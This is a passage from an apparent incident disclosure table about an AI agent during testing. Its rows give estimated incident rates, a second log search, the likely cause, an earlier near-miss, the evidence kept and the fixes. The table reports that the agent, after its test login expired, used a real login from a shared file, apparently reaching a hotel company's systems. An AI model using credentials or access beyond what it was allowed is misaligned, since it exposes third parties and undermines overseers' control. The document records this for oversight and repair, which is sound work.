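| Upper limit | 0.013% of runs, or about 31 incidents in all 240,000 | Public |
| Second search | The testing vendor checked its network logs for the same 60,000 runs without seeing the first results; it found 1 of the 2 incidents and no others, too few for a reliable estimate | Public |
| Likely cause | The test login had expired, and a shared file contained a real one; the developer is still studying why the agent used it | Regulator and learning system |
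| Earlier warnings | A near-miss in December 2026 involved the same file; staff removed the login from one test environment but missed this one | Regulator and learning system |
| Evidence kept | Transcript, model version, instructions, monitor records and the hotel company's access log | Regulator |
| Repair | Staff removed real logins from all test environments on March 12; the auditor will check in June | Public |
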